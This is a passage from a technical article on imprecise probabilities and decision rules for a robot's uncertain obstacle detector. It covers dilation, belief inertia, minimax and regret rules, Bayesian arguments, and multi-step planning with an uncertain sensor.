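With a fixed miss rate and mixed readings, the worst case can lie inside the range. After one "clear" and one "blocked", the result depends on the product *m*(1 − *m*), which is largest at *m* = 0.5. The robot's range stops at 0.30, so its extremes are still at the ends. If the range ran from 0.05 to 0.80, the ends would give 11.7% and 30.8%, but a miss rate of 0.5 would give 41.0%, so a program that checked only the ends would understate the danger.

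In general, if *k* of *n* independent readings are "clear", the chance of an obstacle peaks at *m* = *k*/*n*. With one "clear" and three "blocked", the peak is at 0.25, inside the robot's range. Including this peak raises the upper limit only from 96.6% to 96.7%, because three "blocked" readings already make an obstacle very likely. If the error can vary between readings, the odds contain a separate miss rate for each reading and rise or fall steadily with each rate, so the worst combination always uses the ends of the range.

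### What the rule does not learn

The generalised Bayes rule updates each model but doesn't discard models that predict badly. Suppose engineers show the detector 100 known obstacles and it misses 25. That count is about three billion times more likely at a miss rate of 0.30 than at 0.05. But if each model treats one miss rate as certain, the 0.05 model stays in the set, because Bayes' rule cannot revise a certainty. The robot's range after the next "clear" reading would still be 1.4–7.7%.

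Much the same happens when the prior chance that a crossing is blocked could be anything from 0 to 1. No reading will narrow that range, because updating leaves 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walley was untroubled by it because he thought total ignorance a trivial state that should have trivial results. He also pointed out that priors just short of total ignorance can still give reasonable answers. The robot's case supports him. If the prior range is 1–99%, a single "clear" reading lowers the upper limit only to 97%, but eight independent ones lower it to 1.5%.

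A designer can similarly give each model a spread of possible miss rates instead of a single rate treated as certain. Zhao and colleagues' ranges for event rates narrowed with experience because each starting expectation had a finite weight. Another option is to change the updating rule so that it removes models under which the evidence was extremely improbable, but this idea needs more work, according to the encyclopedia. In the meantime, engineers can retest the detector and recalculate its confidence interval from the new counts, which removes implausible miss rates without relying on the updating rule.

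### Dilation

Now give the robot a different detector and a crossing that is blocked with probability exactly 0.5. The detector is right with the same probability, *a*, whether the way is blocked or clear, and the designer knows only that *a* lies between 0.3 and 0.9. An accuracy below 0.5 is worse than guessing. It might occur if, say, someone may have installed the detector with its two outputs swapped. Because the prior is even, the chance of an obstacle is *a* after "blocked" and 1 − *a* after "clear":

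| | Chance of an obstacle |
|---|---|
| Before any reading | 0.5 |
| After "blocked" | 0.3–0.9 |
| After "clear" | 0.1–0.7 |

Whichever reading arrives, the robot goes from a precise belief to a vague one. This is called *dilation*, and *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) studies when it occurs. Gong and Meng call dilation strict if the interval after every possible reading extends beyond the original interval on both sides.

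Repeated "blocked" readings from this detector widen the interval, because the models disagree about whether such a reading is evidence for or against an obstacle. If the detector's accuracy is fixed and it reports "blocked" twice with independent errors, the chance of an obstacle lies between 15.5% and 98.8%. After ten such reports, the interval covers almost everything from 0 to 1. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) also finds long-run dilation in certain robust Bayesian models. Bayesians often appeal to results in which different starting beliefs "wash out" as evidence accumulates, and Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, describe the supposed contrast between dilation and these results.

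The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation shows a defect in sets of probabilities. In his example, someone writes a claim you know nothing about and its negation on the two sides of a fair coin, with the true one on heads. Paint hides which side is heads. The coin lands with the claim face up. Under the generalised Bayes rule, your probability for heads widens from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1, and it would have done the same if the negation had landed face up.

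White objects that the writing on the upper face seems to have nothing to do with whether the coin landed heads. White also objects that if you know today that you'll hold a certain belief tomorrow whatever you learn, you should arguably hold it already. Philosophers call this idea the *reflection principle*.

The usual reply to the first complaint is that the writing is relevant, but in an unknown direction. Someone confident that the claim is true would take it as strong evidence of heads, and someone confident that the claim is false would take it as strong evidence of tails. Only someone who gave the claim a probability of exactly 1/2 could ignore it. Likewise, a reading of "blocked" is evidence of an obstacle if the detector's accuracy is 0.9 and of a clear path if it is 0.3.

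Each model still satisfies the principle on its own. With a detector accuracy of 0.9, the robot's belief is 0.9 after "blocked" and 0.1 after "clear". The two readings are equally likely, so the average is 0.5, where the robot began. The intervals, 0.3–0.9 after "blocked" and 0.1–0.7 after "clear", obscure this because they don't show which model produced which figure.

For sensors, this reply is fairly convincing. A designer who can't rule out swapped outputs shouldn't want the robot to trust a "blocked" reading or its opposite. But a practical problem remains. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision. A cautious robot may reverse its plan after either reading, which causes trouble when it plans several steps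 ahead.

Dropping sets of probabilities might not solve the problem. Eva and Stern argue in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that a much broader class of theories also allows rational agents to lose opinions as they gather evidence. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, Bradley and Steele examine two other ways to avoid dilation: excluding the credal sets that lead to it and changing the updating rule.

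Testing can establish the first of these for a detector. If the engineers try it at 100 crossings whose state they know and it is right at 70, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its accuracy is about 60–79%. The whole interval is above 50%, so a "blocked" reading is evidence of an obstacle under every model, and the dilation disappears. The robot's original detector never had this problem because, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1, a "clear" reading would be evidence of an obstacle only if the miss rate were above 0.9.

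*Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives dilation as one reason to explore update rules that can narrow beliefs instead. But Gong and Meng find guaranteed narrowing just as odd, because it is unclear why a belief that will become more precise whatever one learns wasn't more precise beforehand.

They compare the rules on the three prisoners puzzle. The authorities have chosen one of three prisoners, A, B and C, at random for parole, and the other two will be executed. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard truthfully says B. If A is the one paroled, the guard could have named either, and he would have named B with some unknown probability δ. Given the guard's answer, A's chance of living is δ/(1 + δ), which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The range is the same if the guard says C, so the generalised Bayes rule dilates A's original probability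 of 1/3 to this range whichever prisoner the guard names.

*Dempster's rule*, an alternative from the theory of belief functions, gives exactly 1/2 in both cases. If the guard names B, the rule assumes he would always have named B, and likewise for C, but these assumptions can't both be true. Someone who bets on the resulting beliefs can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

The robot's original detector shows a milder form of the same fault. Dempster's rule gives a single probability of an obstacle for each reading, 7.7% after "clear" and 70.4% after "blocked". The first is correct only if the miss rate is 0.30, and the second only if it is 0.05. Weighted by how often each reading occurs, the two probabilities average 21.5% or more for every miss rate in the range, although the prior was 20%. The generalised Bayes rule gives vaguer answers, but its assumptions about the miss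 rate are the same for both readings.

### How much noise takes away

Some faults weaken a reading without reversing its meaning. A loose connection might make a detector return random output part of the time, whatever is in front of it. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Finite Reliability Representations*, calculate how much such noise costs. They write the degraded sensor model as

$$O_\lambda(z \mid s) = (1-\lambda)\,O_0(z \mid s) + \lambda\, q(z)$$

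where *O*₀(*z* | *s*) is the original probability of reading *z* in state *s*, λ is the probability of noise, and *q* is the distribution of the noisy readings, which is the same in every state.

To measure how well a sensor tells two beliefs apart, they work out the probability of each reading under each belief and take the total variation distance between the results. The noise term λ*q*(*z*) is the same under both beliefs, so it cancels when one subtracts them. What remains is the original distance times 1 − λ:

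$$d_\lambda(b, b') = (1-\lambda)\, d_0(b, b')$$

If noise replaces the sensor's reading a fraction λ of the time, the sensor loses exactly that fraction of its power to tell the beliefs apart. For example, if the robot's detector has a miss rate of 0.05, it reports "blocked" 95% of the time at a blocked crossing and 10% of the time at a clear one, a distance of 0.85. If noise replaces the reading 20% of the time, the distance falls to 0.68.

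Yoon and Kim state the result for a single value of λ. When λ lies within a range, the formula holds for each value, so the largest λ gives the worst case. If noise affects 0% to 30% of readings, the detector keeps 70% to 100% of its power, and the distance is between 0.595 and 0.85.

The robot's belief also becomes a range. If the noise is an even mix of "clear" and "blocked", the chance of an obstacle after "clear" rises from 1.4% without noise to 5.6% at λ = 0.3. Crossing remains the better action until λ reaches about 0.26. Even if λ could be anything from 0 to 1, the chance after "clear" would never exceed the prior of 20%, and the chance after "blocked" would never fall below it. At worst, this kind of noise makes a reading useless, so uncertainty about it doesn't cause strict dilation here.

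The formula applies only if the noise does not depend on the state. In the contamination model, the unexplained part of a detector's behaviour can differ between blocked and clear crossings. If ε is 0.2 and the detector always gives the wrong answer in that part, the miss rate becomes 0.24 and the false-alarm rate 0.28, so the distance is 0.48 instead of 0.68. The formula also doesn't cover fog that hides obstacles but leaves clear crossings looking clear.

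Yoon and Kim also caution against reading too much into the loss. A noisier sensor doesn't always let a system work with a coarser set of beliefs, because small differences in belief may matter more to its decisions when sensing is poor.

### Software that computes with sets

A programmer can now write such models almost as easily as ordinary probabilistic ones. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) presents IMP, a Haskell library of about 1,200 lines. An IMP program can contain coin flips whose probability is known, unknown, or known only to lie in an interval. In one example, a robot must make two successful moves to reach its goal, and each succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. IMP calculates that the robot's chance of arriving is between 0.36 and 0.81. IMP can also condition on observations, applying Bayes' rule separately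 for each setting of the unknowns.

Every unknown has a name, and the names determine which unknowns are the same. If the robot's "clear" and "blocked" readings had separately named miss rates, the result would be 8.9–44.2%, compared with 11.7–36.8% if both readings shared one choice between the two end rates. Another recent system, noDice, leaves its unknowns unnamed. Liell-Cock and Staton say this makes some natural rearrangements of a program invalid.

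IMP can also show that an unknown doesn't affect the answer. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show host opens a losing door and offers the player a switch. Liell-Cock and Staton leave the host's preference between doors unknown, and the chance of winning by switching is still exactly 2/3. A designer who got such a result for an error rate could skip measuring it.

The main obstacle is computing time. Exact bounds require a calculation for every combination of extreme settings, so 20 unknowns need about a million. No general shortcut is likely, because the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe has no efficient solution. IMP offers two approximations:

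- Interval arithmetic takes a single pass and never gives bounds that are too narrow, but they may be much too wide. For one program with an expected score of exactly 0, it returns −5 to 5.
- Gradient search adjusts the unknowns step by step towards the worst case. It can stop too early and report a range that is too narrow. On a family of urn problems, it stayed accurate up to nine colours.

For a safety check, the first kind of error is easier to live with.

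Even the exact method can give the wrong limits when the error rate is fixed. IMP represents an interval as an unknown choice between its two ends. If a program makes that choice once and uses it for both readings, it covers the end rates and mixtures of them, but not a detector with a constant rate in between. With the range of 0.05 to 0.80, it would report an upper limit of 30.8%, although the true limit is 41.0%, reached at a rate of 0.5. The programmer would have to add intermediate rates as further options.

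## Choosing an action when the sensor models disagree

After one "clear" reading, the robot's expected loss is between 1.4 and 7.7 if it crosses, depending on the detector's miss rate, and 5 if it waits. The designer therefore has to choose a rule for acting on that range, and the standard rules lead to different actions.

Write *L*(*a*, *m*) for the expected loss of action *a*, given the reading, when the miss rate is *m*. Four of the rules give every action a score and take the action with the lowest:

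- The *minimax rule* uses the largest expected loss over the range, max *L*(*a*, *m*).
- The *minimax regret rule* uses the largest *regret*, which is the action's expected loss minus that of the best action at the same miss rate.
- *Bayesian averaging* puts a prior distribution on the miss rate, updates it with the reading and uses the average expected loss.
- The *Hurwicz rule*, after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, uses α times the largest expected loss plus 1 − α times the smallest. The designer picks α.

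The other three only discard actions, and may leave several:

- *E-admissibility* keeps an action if it has the lowest expected loss under at least one model in the set.
- *Maximality* discards an action if some single alternative has a lower expected loss under every model.
- *Interval dominance* discards an action if its smallest expected loss is above the largest expected loss of some alternative.

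| Rule | What it compares | Crossing | Waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | largest expected loss | 7.7 | 5 | wait |
| Minimax regret | largest regret | 2.7 | 3.6 | cross |
| Bayesian averaging, uniform prior | average expected loss | 4.6 | 5 | cross |
| Hurwicz | weighted worst and best | 1.4 + 6.3α | 5 | cross if α is below 0.57 |
| E-admissibility | best at some miss rate? | yes, below 0.19 | yes, above 0.19 | either |
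| Maximality | beaten throughout by one alternative? | no | no | either |
| Interval dominance | smallest loss above another's largest? | no | no | either |

The two regrets come from opposite ends of the range. At a miss rate of 0.30, crossing has a loss of 7.7, compared with 5 for waiting. At 0.05, waiting still has a loss of 5, but crossing has a loss of only 1.4. It is normal for decision rules to disagree in this way, and Troffaes (2007) demonstrates it for several of the same rules on another small example in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*.

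### Judging by the worst case

Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, thought the minimax rule generally reasonable when no prior distribution exists or the experimenter doesn't know it. The rule appeals to designers because it guarantees a limit on expected loss across the known range. If the robot waits, its expected loss is 5 at every miss rate in that range, and a reviewer can confirm this without first agreeing on a prior.

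Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) later argued from people's preferences in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper published as an article in 1989. They start from a second experiment of Ellsberg's, with two urns that each hold 100 balls, all black or red. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, and urn B holds them in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of the next ball drawn pays $100. People tend to be indifferent between the colours within each urn but would rather bet on urn A. No single probability fits these preferences, because both colours in urn B would need a chance below one half.

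In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, people know too little about urn B to form a single prior, so they consider a set of priors and judge each bet by its lowest expected value. If the share of black balls in urn B could be anything from 30% to 70%, a bet on either colour has a lowest expected value of $30, compared with $50 for urn A.

Their theorem gives conditions under which a person's choices must follow this pattern. Some are familiar from ordinary expected-utility theory: the person can rank all the options consistently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and an option that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. Two other conditions distinguish the theorem from that theory.

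*Uncertainty aversion* is the assumption that if two options are equally good, tossing a fair coin to choose between them is no worse than either. In urn B, using a coin toss to choose between betting on black and betting on red gives exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains, so the coin removes the uncertainty about the probability of winning.

*Certainty independence* says that a preference between two options doesn't change when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same constant option, meaning one whose prospects don't depend on the unknown state. The standard independence axiom requires this for mixtures with any option, and the urns show why someone might reject that. Suppose a person prefers a bet on black from urn A to a bet on black from urn B, and a coin toss then decides whether each bet is replaced with a bet on red from urn B. The first mixture wins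 with a probability between 40% and 60%, and the second with a probability of exactly 50%. The person now prefers the second, because red from urn B is a hedge against black from urn B. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the standard axiom ignores hedging.

A person who satisfies all the conditions ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors. This is the minimax rule, stated for gains instead of losses. Unless the person is indifferent among all options, their preferences determine the set uniquely.

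The robot's set instead comes from a detector test and a judgement about untested obstacles. The theorem shows that a minimax designer can be consistent, but not that a designer should dislike uncertainty. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, calls results of this type a "convenient redescription" of behaviour and denies that they explain it. *Can Imprecise Probabilities Be Practically Motivated?* goes further and challenges the idea that ambiguity aversion is desirable.

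The minimax choice is also hard to rely on in practice because it depends entirely on the upper edge of the range. Suppose the engineers had run the larger test and found 120 misses in 1,000 trials, which puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about 14%. If the designer allows for one obstacle in 20 being of an untested kind that the detector always misses, the limit rises to about 18% and the robot crosses. If the allowance is one in eight, the limit rises to about 25% and the robot waits. So even after 1,000 trials, the robot's action depends on an allowance that nobody has measured.

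### Regret and the list of options

Savage thought Wald's minimax rule too pessimistic and suggested minimizing the largest regret instead. For example, suppose the loss from waiting is 7.6 instead of 5. Under minimax, the system still waits because the largest loss from crossing is 7.7, although crossing is better at every miss rate from 5% up to 29.6%. Under minimax regret, the system crosses because the largest regret from crossing is only 0.1, compared with 6.2 from waiting.

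Regret depends on both ends of the range. With the loss from waiting back at 5, if the designer raises the lower limit on the miss rate from 5% to 10%, the largest regret from waiting falls from 3.6 to 2.3. That is below the 2.7 for crossing, so the robot now waits. It switches from crossing to waiting at a lower limit of about 8.5%. The designer got 5% by rounding down from 6.4%, and a safety reviewer might well not question the optimistic end of a range.

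Minimax regret also changes if the robot may choose at random. Crossing with a probability of 57% keeps the largest regret to about 1.5 at both ends, which is lower than with either action alone, but a random choice would be hard to defend after a collision.

The best-known objection is that regret depends on which options are considered. For example, the robot might have a third action, calling a crew to clear the crossing. A needless call has a loss of 6. If there is an obstacle, the loss is −30, a net benefit, because removing it helps other robots. After a "clear" reading, the expected loss of calling is 5.5 at a miss rate of 0.05 and 3.2 at 0.30.

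| Action | Largest regret, two options | Largest regret, three options |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Wait | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Call the crew | – | 4.1 |

The robot switches from crossing to waiting because of an option it doesn't take. A software update that adds a manoeuvre could therefore change the robot's behaviour at crossings where it never uses that manoeuvre.

Nehring argues that some dependence on the list of options is legitimate, using a version of Pascal's wager with many rival gods. A secular life is worth 0 if there is no god and −10 if there is one. Following a faith is worth 9 if its own god exists, −11 if another does and −1 if none does. If the only options are one faith and the secular life, the largest regret is 1 for the faith and 19 for the secular life. If every faith is an option, the largest regret for each faith is 20 and the secular life's is still 19, so minimax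 regret switches from the faith to the secular life.

Nehring thinks a reasonable person could switch too. Following one faith means acting as if its god had a probability of at least 5%. With more than 20 equally plausible faiths, nobody can believe that of all of them, and there is no reason to believe it of just one. So when the options are equally plausible rivals, that is a reason not to pick any of them. This defence works for symmetrical options, such as 25 unexplored corridors, but it doesn't obviously extend to the clearing crew, which isn't a rival version of crossing.

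### Adjustable caution

The Hurwicz rule scores each action by a weighted average of its worst and best cases. The designer sets α, the weight on the worst case, according to how cautious the robot should be. Setting α to 1 gives minimax, and setting it to 0 counts only the best case. The robot's choice changes at α = 0.57, and no test of the detector could show whether α should be above or below that value. The rule also leaves out every case between the best and the worst.

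Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed an alternative in 2005, the *smooth ambiguity model*, which uses the whole range. In terms of losses, it scores an action by

$$V(a) = \sum_i w_i\, \phi\big(L(a, m_i)\big)$$

Here *wᵢ* is the weight on the sensor model with miss rate *mᵢ*, and φ is an increasing function that can penalise large expected losses more than proportionally. If φ is linear, the method reduces to Bayesian averaging, and as φ curves more steeply, the result approaches minimax.

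Suppose the designer considers only miss rates of 0.05 and 0.30, equally likely before the reading, and lets φ square the expected loss. Waiting has the lower score, 25 against 31.5 for crossing, so the robot waits, even though crossing has the lower average expected loss, at 4.6. If the prior is spread evenly over the whole range, crossing scores 24.8 and the robot crosses by a narrow margin. The model separates what the designer believes about the detector from how much the designer dislikes not knowing, which is useful in a review. It also means the designer has to defend both the prior weights and the choice of φ.

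### Rules that leave the choice open

The philosopher Isaac Levi advocated E-admissibility, and Walley favoured the more permissive maximality. The two rules give the same answer for a choice between two actions, apart from ties, but with a third action available, maximality can permit an action that E-admissibility rules out.

Suppose the robot can also creep across. Creeping adds a loss of 3 for the extra time and, if the way is blocked, another 45 for a gentler collision, so its expected loss runs from 3.6 to 6.5. It is worse than crossing at normal speed when the miss rate is low and worse than waiting when the miss rate is high. E-admissibility discards creeping because it is not the best of the three at any miss rate. Maximality keeps it because neither alternative is better throughout the range.

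Suppose the robot can also cross with its lights on in full daylight, which costs 1 more than plain crossing and achieves nothing. Maximality discards this action because plain crossing is always better. Interval dominance keeps it because its cost range of 2.4–8.7 overlaps the 1.4–7.7 for plain crossing. Interval dominance is crude, but it needs only the lowest and highest expected cost of each action.

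Bradley, in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, argues that under severe uncertainty, a rational agent may be able to do no more than rule out some options. Optimising with probabilities that may be faulty does not guarantee a good result. A robot that reports "both actions remain open" gives its operators accurate information about the evidence that they would not get if it always named a single best action.

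Critics reply that maximality makes it too easy to leave a question open. A designer can keep two actions by finding, for each, a plausible miss rate at which it does badly, without asking how likely those rates are. Critics say this resembles motivated reasoning. The designer may have built the range carefully, but only its ends affect the decision. If waiting has a loss of 7.6, maximality permits waiting even though crossing is better over 98% of the range.

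The criticism is fair if the designer knows that miss rates near 0.30 are improbable. But the designer can then build that knowledge into the model by replacing the set of miss rates with a set of priors over them that all give little weight to the top of the range. If the designer has no such knowledge, the 98% is only a length, not a probability.

The robot must still choose among the remaining actions. Levi suggested comparing their worst cases, which here means waiting. A designer could also fix a safe default, hand the choice to a person, or have the robot look again. After a second, independent "clear" reading, the robot crosses under all seven rules. Researchers continue to propose new rules, with mixed success. *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (Bradley 2019) shows that it is hard to justify ambiguity aversion over a series of choices under any of the recent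 proposals by Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud.

### The case for a single prior

Bayesians think the designer should choose one prior for the miss rate and minimise the average loss under it. Part of their argument is that probabilities should be coherent. Suppose someone gives "blocked" a probability of 0.3 and "clear" a probability of 0.8, and will therefore pay $30 and $80 for tickets that each return $100 if the named state is true. Someone who buys both tickets at those prices pays $110 and is certain to get back only $100. Bayesians call this guaranteed loss a *Dutch book*, and only betting prices that obey the rules of probability are safe from it.

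The Dutch book argument assumes that a person would buy or sell each ticket at the same price. Someone with a set of probabilities can buy a ticket for at most the lowest probability in the set and sell it for at least the highest, and then no combination of such bets guarantees a loss. Bradley criticises Dutch book arguments and the theorems that derive a single probability function from axioms about preference. The Dutch book argument seems to establish less than Bayesians want, but rules that use sets of probabilities also have problems when decisions are made over time, which matter for planning.

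Wald's results on *complete classes*, collections of rules that a decision-maker need never look beyond, further support the Bayesian approach. A rule is *dominated* if another is at least as good under every model and better under at least one. In the simplest case, with finitely many models and actions and with random choice allowed, every undominated rule minimises the average loss under some prior. With infinitely many models, the result needs further conditions, and the undominated rules may include limits of Bayes rules.

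Creeping, for example, is not the best action at any miss rate or under any prior over miss rates, so the theorem implies that some other strategy dominates it. If *p* is the chance of an obstacle, a robot that crosses with probability 0.45 and otherwise waits has an expected loss of 0.45 × 100*p* + 0.55 × 5, or 45*p* + 2.75. Creeping has an expected loss of 45*p* + 3, which is 0.25 higher at every miss rate.

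A Bayesian can also use the theorem to question the minimax designer's choice. Waiting after "clear" is the best action only if the average miss rate is above 0.19, so a designer who makes the robot wait acts as if they believe this. If they do, they could say so and use the belief as a prior. Otherwise, it is unclear why the robot should act on it.

However, the theorem guarantees that a prior exists without identifying it. The theorem rules out creeping, but crossing and waiting are both undominated, so the choice between them depends on the prior over the miss rate. With a uniform prior on the miss rate, the robot crosses. A designer could instead use a uniform prior on the chance of missing the same obstacle twice in a row, which is *m*² if the errors are independent and the rate is fixed. This prior looks just as neutral, but it gives an average miss rate of 0.205 and an expected loss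 of 5.4 from crossing, so the robot waits.

A good Bayesian wouldn't rely on either of these priors, because the engineers have data. Their 12 misses in 100 trials make rates near 12% much more plausible than rates near 20%. The minimax rule doesn't use that information once the range is set. Updating a uniform prior between 0 and 1 on the trials gives an average miss rate of 12.7%. If the share of untested obstacles that the detector always misses is uniformly distributed between zero and one in eight, the overall average rises to 18.2%. The expected loss of crossing is then 4.8, and the robot crosses by a small margin. If the designer is sure that the share is one in eight, the loss is 6.2 and the robot waits.

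This is a better argument for averaging than any appeal to neutrality, because it uses all the test results and shows that the decision depends on one figure that engineers could measure. It still requires a judgement about untested obstacles, and someone who has no basis for a distribution over that share has to invent one.

### A comparison with simulated bets

*Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, by Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, gives some evidence about which approach performs better by simulating a betting game on a coin of unknown bias. After every four tosses, a player may bet on the fifth or abstain, at a price that varies from game to game. One player is a Bayesian with a flat prior. The others start with a set of priors ranging from strongly biased towards heads to strongly biased towards tails, and use nine different decision rules.

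In tests of 1,000 games, the Bayesian player earned significantly more than the set-based players on average across five coin biases. Some set-based players matched it at particular biases, but none did better. Surprisingly, the Bayesian was also the best at avoiding a net loss, because its early winnings covered its unlucky bets. Radzvilas and colleagues use the term *Ambiguity Dilemma* for the finding that a wider set represents ignorance more faithfully but leads to worse decisions.

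Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, give an example of how this happens. A player has seen 24 heads in 25 tosses, and a bet on heads makes money on average if the chance of heads is above 55%. A Bayesian with a flat prior estimates that chance at 93% and bets on heads. A set-based player still has a range of 20–98.4%. That player abstains under maximin (minimax in terms of gains) or minimax regret, but bets on heads under the Hurwicz rule with a weight of only 0.25 on the worst case.

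That optimistic Hurwicz player had the best results of any set-based player, and maximin had the worst. With a coin that landed heads 90% of the time, maximin abstained in about 77 games out of 1,000 and minimax regret in about 25. Interval dominance with a random tie-break earned about as little as maximin and had a net loss far more often than any other rule. It earned considerably more with an optimistic tie-break, so the random tie-break caused much of its poor result. Replacing the generalised Bayes rule with Dempster's rule made almost no difference.

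The starting set explains much of this. Each of its extreme priors carries as much weight as 100 earlier tosses, so 25 real tosses hardly change it. A designer with a narrower set would lose less, as Radzvilas and colleagues accept, but would be claiming to know more. Another possible remedy is to discard models that predict badly. In *Ambiguity coherence and performance*, Peden et al. examine one such rule, Alpha Cut, and conclude that it doesn't represent ambiguity, coherence and performance well together.

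The game also differs from a street crossing in ways that favour the Bayesian. No bet could lose more than 1, the coin's bias never changed, and every player saw every toss, even after abstaining. For the robot, a collision is 20 times as bad as a wait, the detector may deteriorate, and waiting usually doesn't reveal whether there was an obstacle. A badly chosen single prior can also do much worse than a flat one. The results are a good reason not to use minimax by default for low-stakes, repeated decisions, but they provide little evidence about dangerous ones.

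### Matching the rule to the task

A designer should first check whether the rules lead to different actions. If the loss from a collision is set at 1,000 instead of 100, the expected loss of crossing is between 14 and 77, and every rule selects waiting. For the most serious harms, the choice of rule may matter less than whether the loss figures are accurate.

If the rules disagree, minimax is easiest to justify when the harm is irreversible, because a good average over many trips does not undo an injury the robot causes on the first. Minimax also needs a range whose upper end people trust. If that end is largely a guess, the designer can average under several priors and see whether the action changes, or use information-gap analysis to find how much error a choice can tolerate.

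Minimax regret makes more sense when excessive caution does real damage, for instance when a waiting robot blocks a hospital corridor. The designer should fix the list of options in advance and check the lower end of the range as carefully as the upper end. Rules that leave several actions open suit systems that can pass the decision to a person or take another measurement, but they work poorly in a system that must act within half a second and whose designer gave little thought to how it breaks ties.

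Frequent repetition favours averaging over the possible miss rates, though perhaps less than one might expect. Over 1,000 "clear" readings, the luck of individual crossings largely cancels out, but uncertainty about a fixed miss rate remains because all 1,000 readings share that rate. If the rate is 0.30, a robot that always crosses loses about 7,700, compared with 5,000 if it always waits. Averaging has a firmer basis when a company runs 500 robots whose detectors have different miss rates, because the company can estimate the average and will bear roughly the loss it implies.

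Repetition also allows a system to learn, and some successful learning methods are optimistic. The *upper confidence bound* algorithm, for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown average rewards, picks the option with the highest plausible reward. Either the option is as good as estimated, or the system learns that it isn't. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) extends this to options that each have an unknown credal set, from which an adversary picks the outcome probabilities in every round. The thesis compares the learner's reward with the best it could have guaranteed if it had known the sets, and proves a limit on the total shortfall for certain classes of problem. The learner is pessimistic about what will happen within each set but optimistic about which set it faces. That could work well for a robot choosing between delivery routes, where a mistake wastes a few minutes.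 At the crossing, testing an optimistic estimate would mean risking a collision.

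## Planning over many steps with an uncertain sensor

Most robots repeatedly take a reading and then act, so each choice has to allow for the ones that follow. If a robot uses a single probability distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule, a plan with the lowest expected loss at the start will still have the lowest expected loss after any reading that can occur. But a robot that uses the minimax rule can choose a plan and then reject it after the next reading, whichever reading arrives.

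For example, the robot might use the detector whose accuracy lies between 0.3 and 0.9 at a crossing that is blocked with probability 0.5. It can take a detour that saves 1.1 minutes if the crossing is blocked and loses 0.9 minutes if it is clear. The figures below are minutes saved, so the lowest is the worst case.

| Reading | Chance of an obstacle | Expected gain from the detour |
|---|---|---|
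| none | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "blocked" | 0.3–0.9 | −0.3 to 0.9 |
| "clear" | 0.1–0.7 | −0.7 to 0.5 |

Without a reading, the robot takes the detour and expects to gain 0.1 minutes. After either reading, the worst-case gain is negative, so it skips the detour and gains nothing. The robot can work this out before it looks, so by its own rule it should accept a delay of up to 0.1 minutes to have the detector switched off.

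The cause is dilation, in which a belief interval widens whichever reading arrives. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2011) gives a starker example. An agent must predict a quantity that is 1 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 0, after seeing a signal that could be related to the quantity in any way. Before the signal arrives, the minimax plan is to predict 1 whatever the signal, which is wrong a third of the time. Once it arrives, the probability of a 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, and the minimax choice is to toss a fair coin, which is wrong half the time.

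There are at least three ways out, and each has a price.

### Committing to a policy in advance

Grünwald and Halpern explain the contradiction as a confusion between two games. In both, the agent plays against a bookie who picks a distribution from the set. If the bookie has to pick before the reading, the agent's minimax strategy is the best whole policy. If the bookie picks after seeing the reading, the agent should update every distribution on the reading and then choose again. In that second game, the bookie may make better use of the reading than the agent does, so looking at it can leave the agent worse off. An agent avoids the contradiction if it knows which game it is in and keeps to the strategy for that game.

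The detector's accuracy does not change after it gives a reading, so the game in which the bookie picks first fits the robot better. In that game, the robot should compare whole policies. If the detector's accuracy is *a*, a policy of taking the detour only after "blocked" has an expected gain of *a* − 0.45, and a policy of taking it only after "clear" has an expected gain of 0.55 − *a*.

| Policy | Gain at accuracy 0.3 | Gain at accuracy 0.9 |
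|---|---|---|
| Always take the detour | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only after "blocked" | −0.15 | 0.45 |
| Only after "clear" | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

Always taking the detour has the best worst-case outcome. The robot commits to the detour and ignores the sensor reading, so it has no reason to give anything up to avoid getting the reading.

The commitment is hard to keep because, when the sensor reads "blocked", the robot has to take the detour even though the minimax rule, applied at that moment, rejects it. Many robots replan whenever their map changes, and a robot that replans with the minimax rule will drop the detour. Searching over whole policies also takes a lot of computation. With two readings and two actions at each step, there are 4 deterministic policies for one step, 64 for two steps and more than 4 × 10¹⁸ for five.

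### Enlarging the set

A designer can instead choose a set for which planning step by step and planning as a whole always agree. The condition is a form of the rectangularity that separate bounds on error rates have, applied over time. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider stated it in its general form in 2003. For one reading *x* and one unknown state *y*, a set 𝓜 is rectangular if it contains every distribution of the form

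$$P(x, y) = P_0(x)\, P_x(y \mid x), \qquad P_0, P_x \in \mathcal{M}$$

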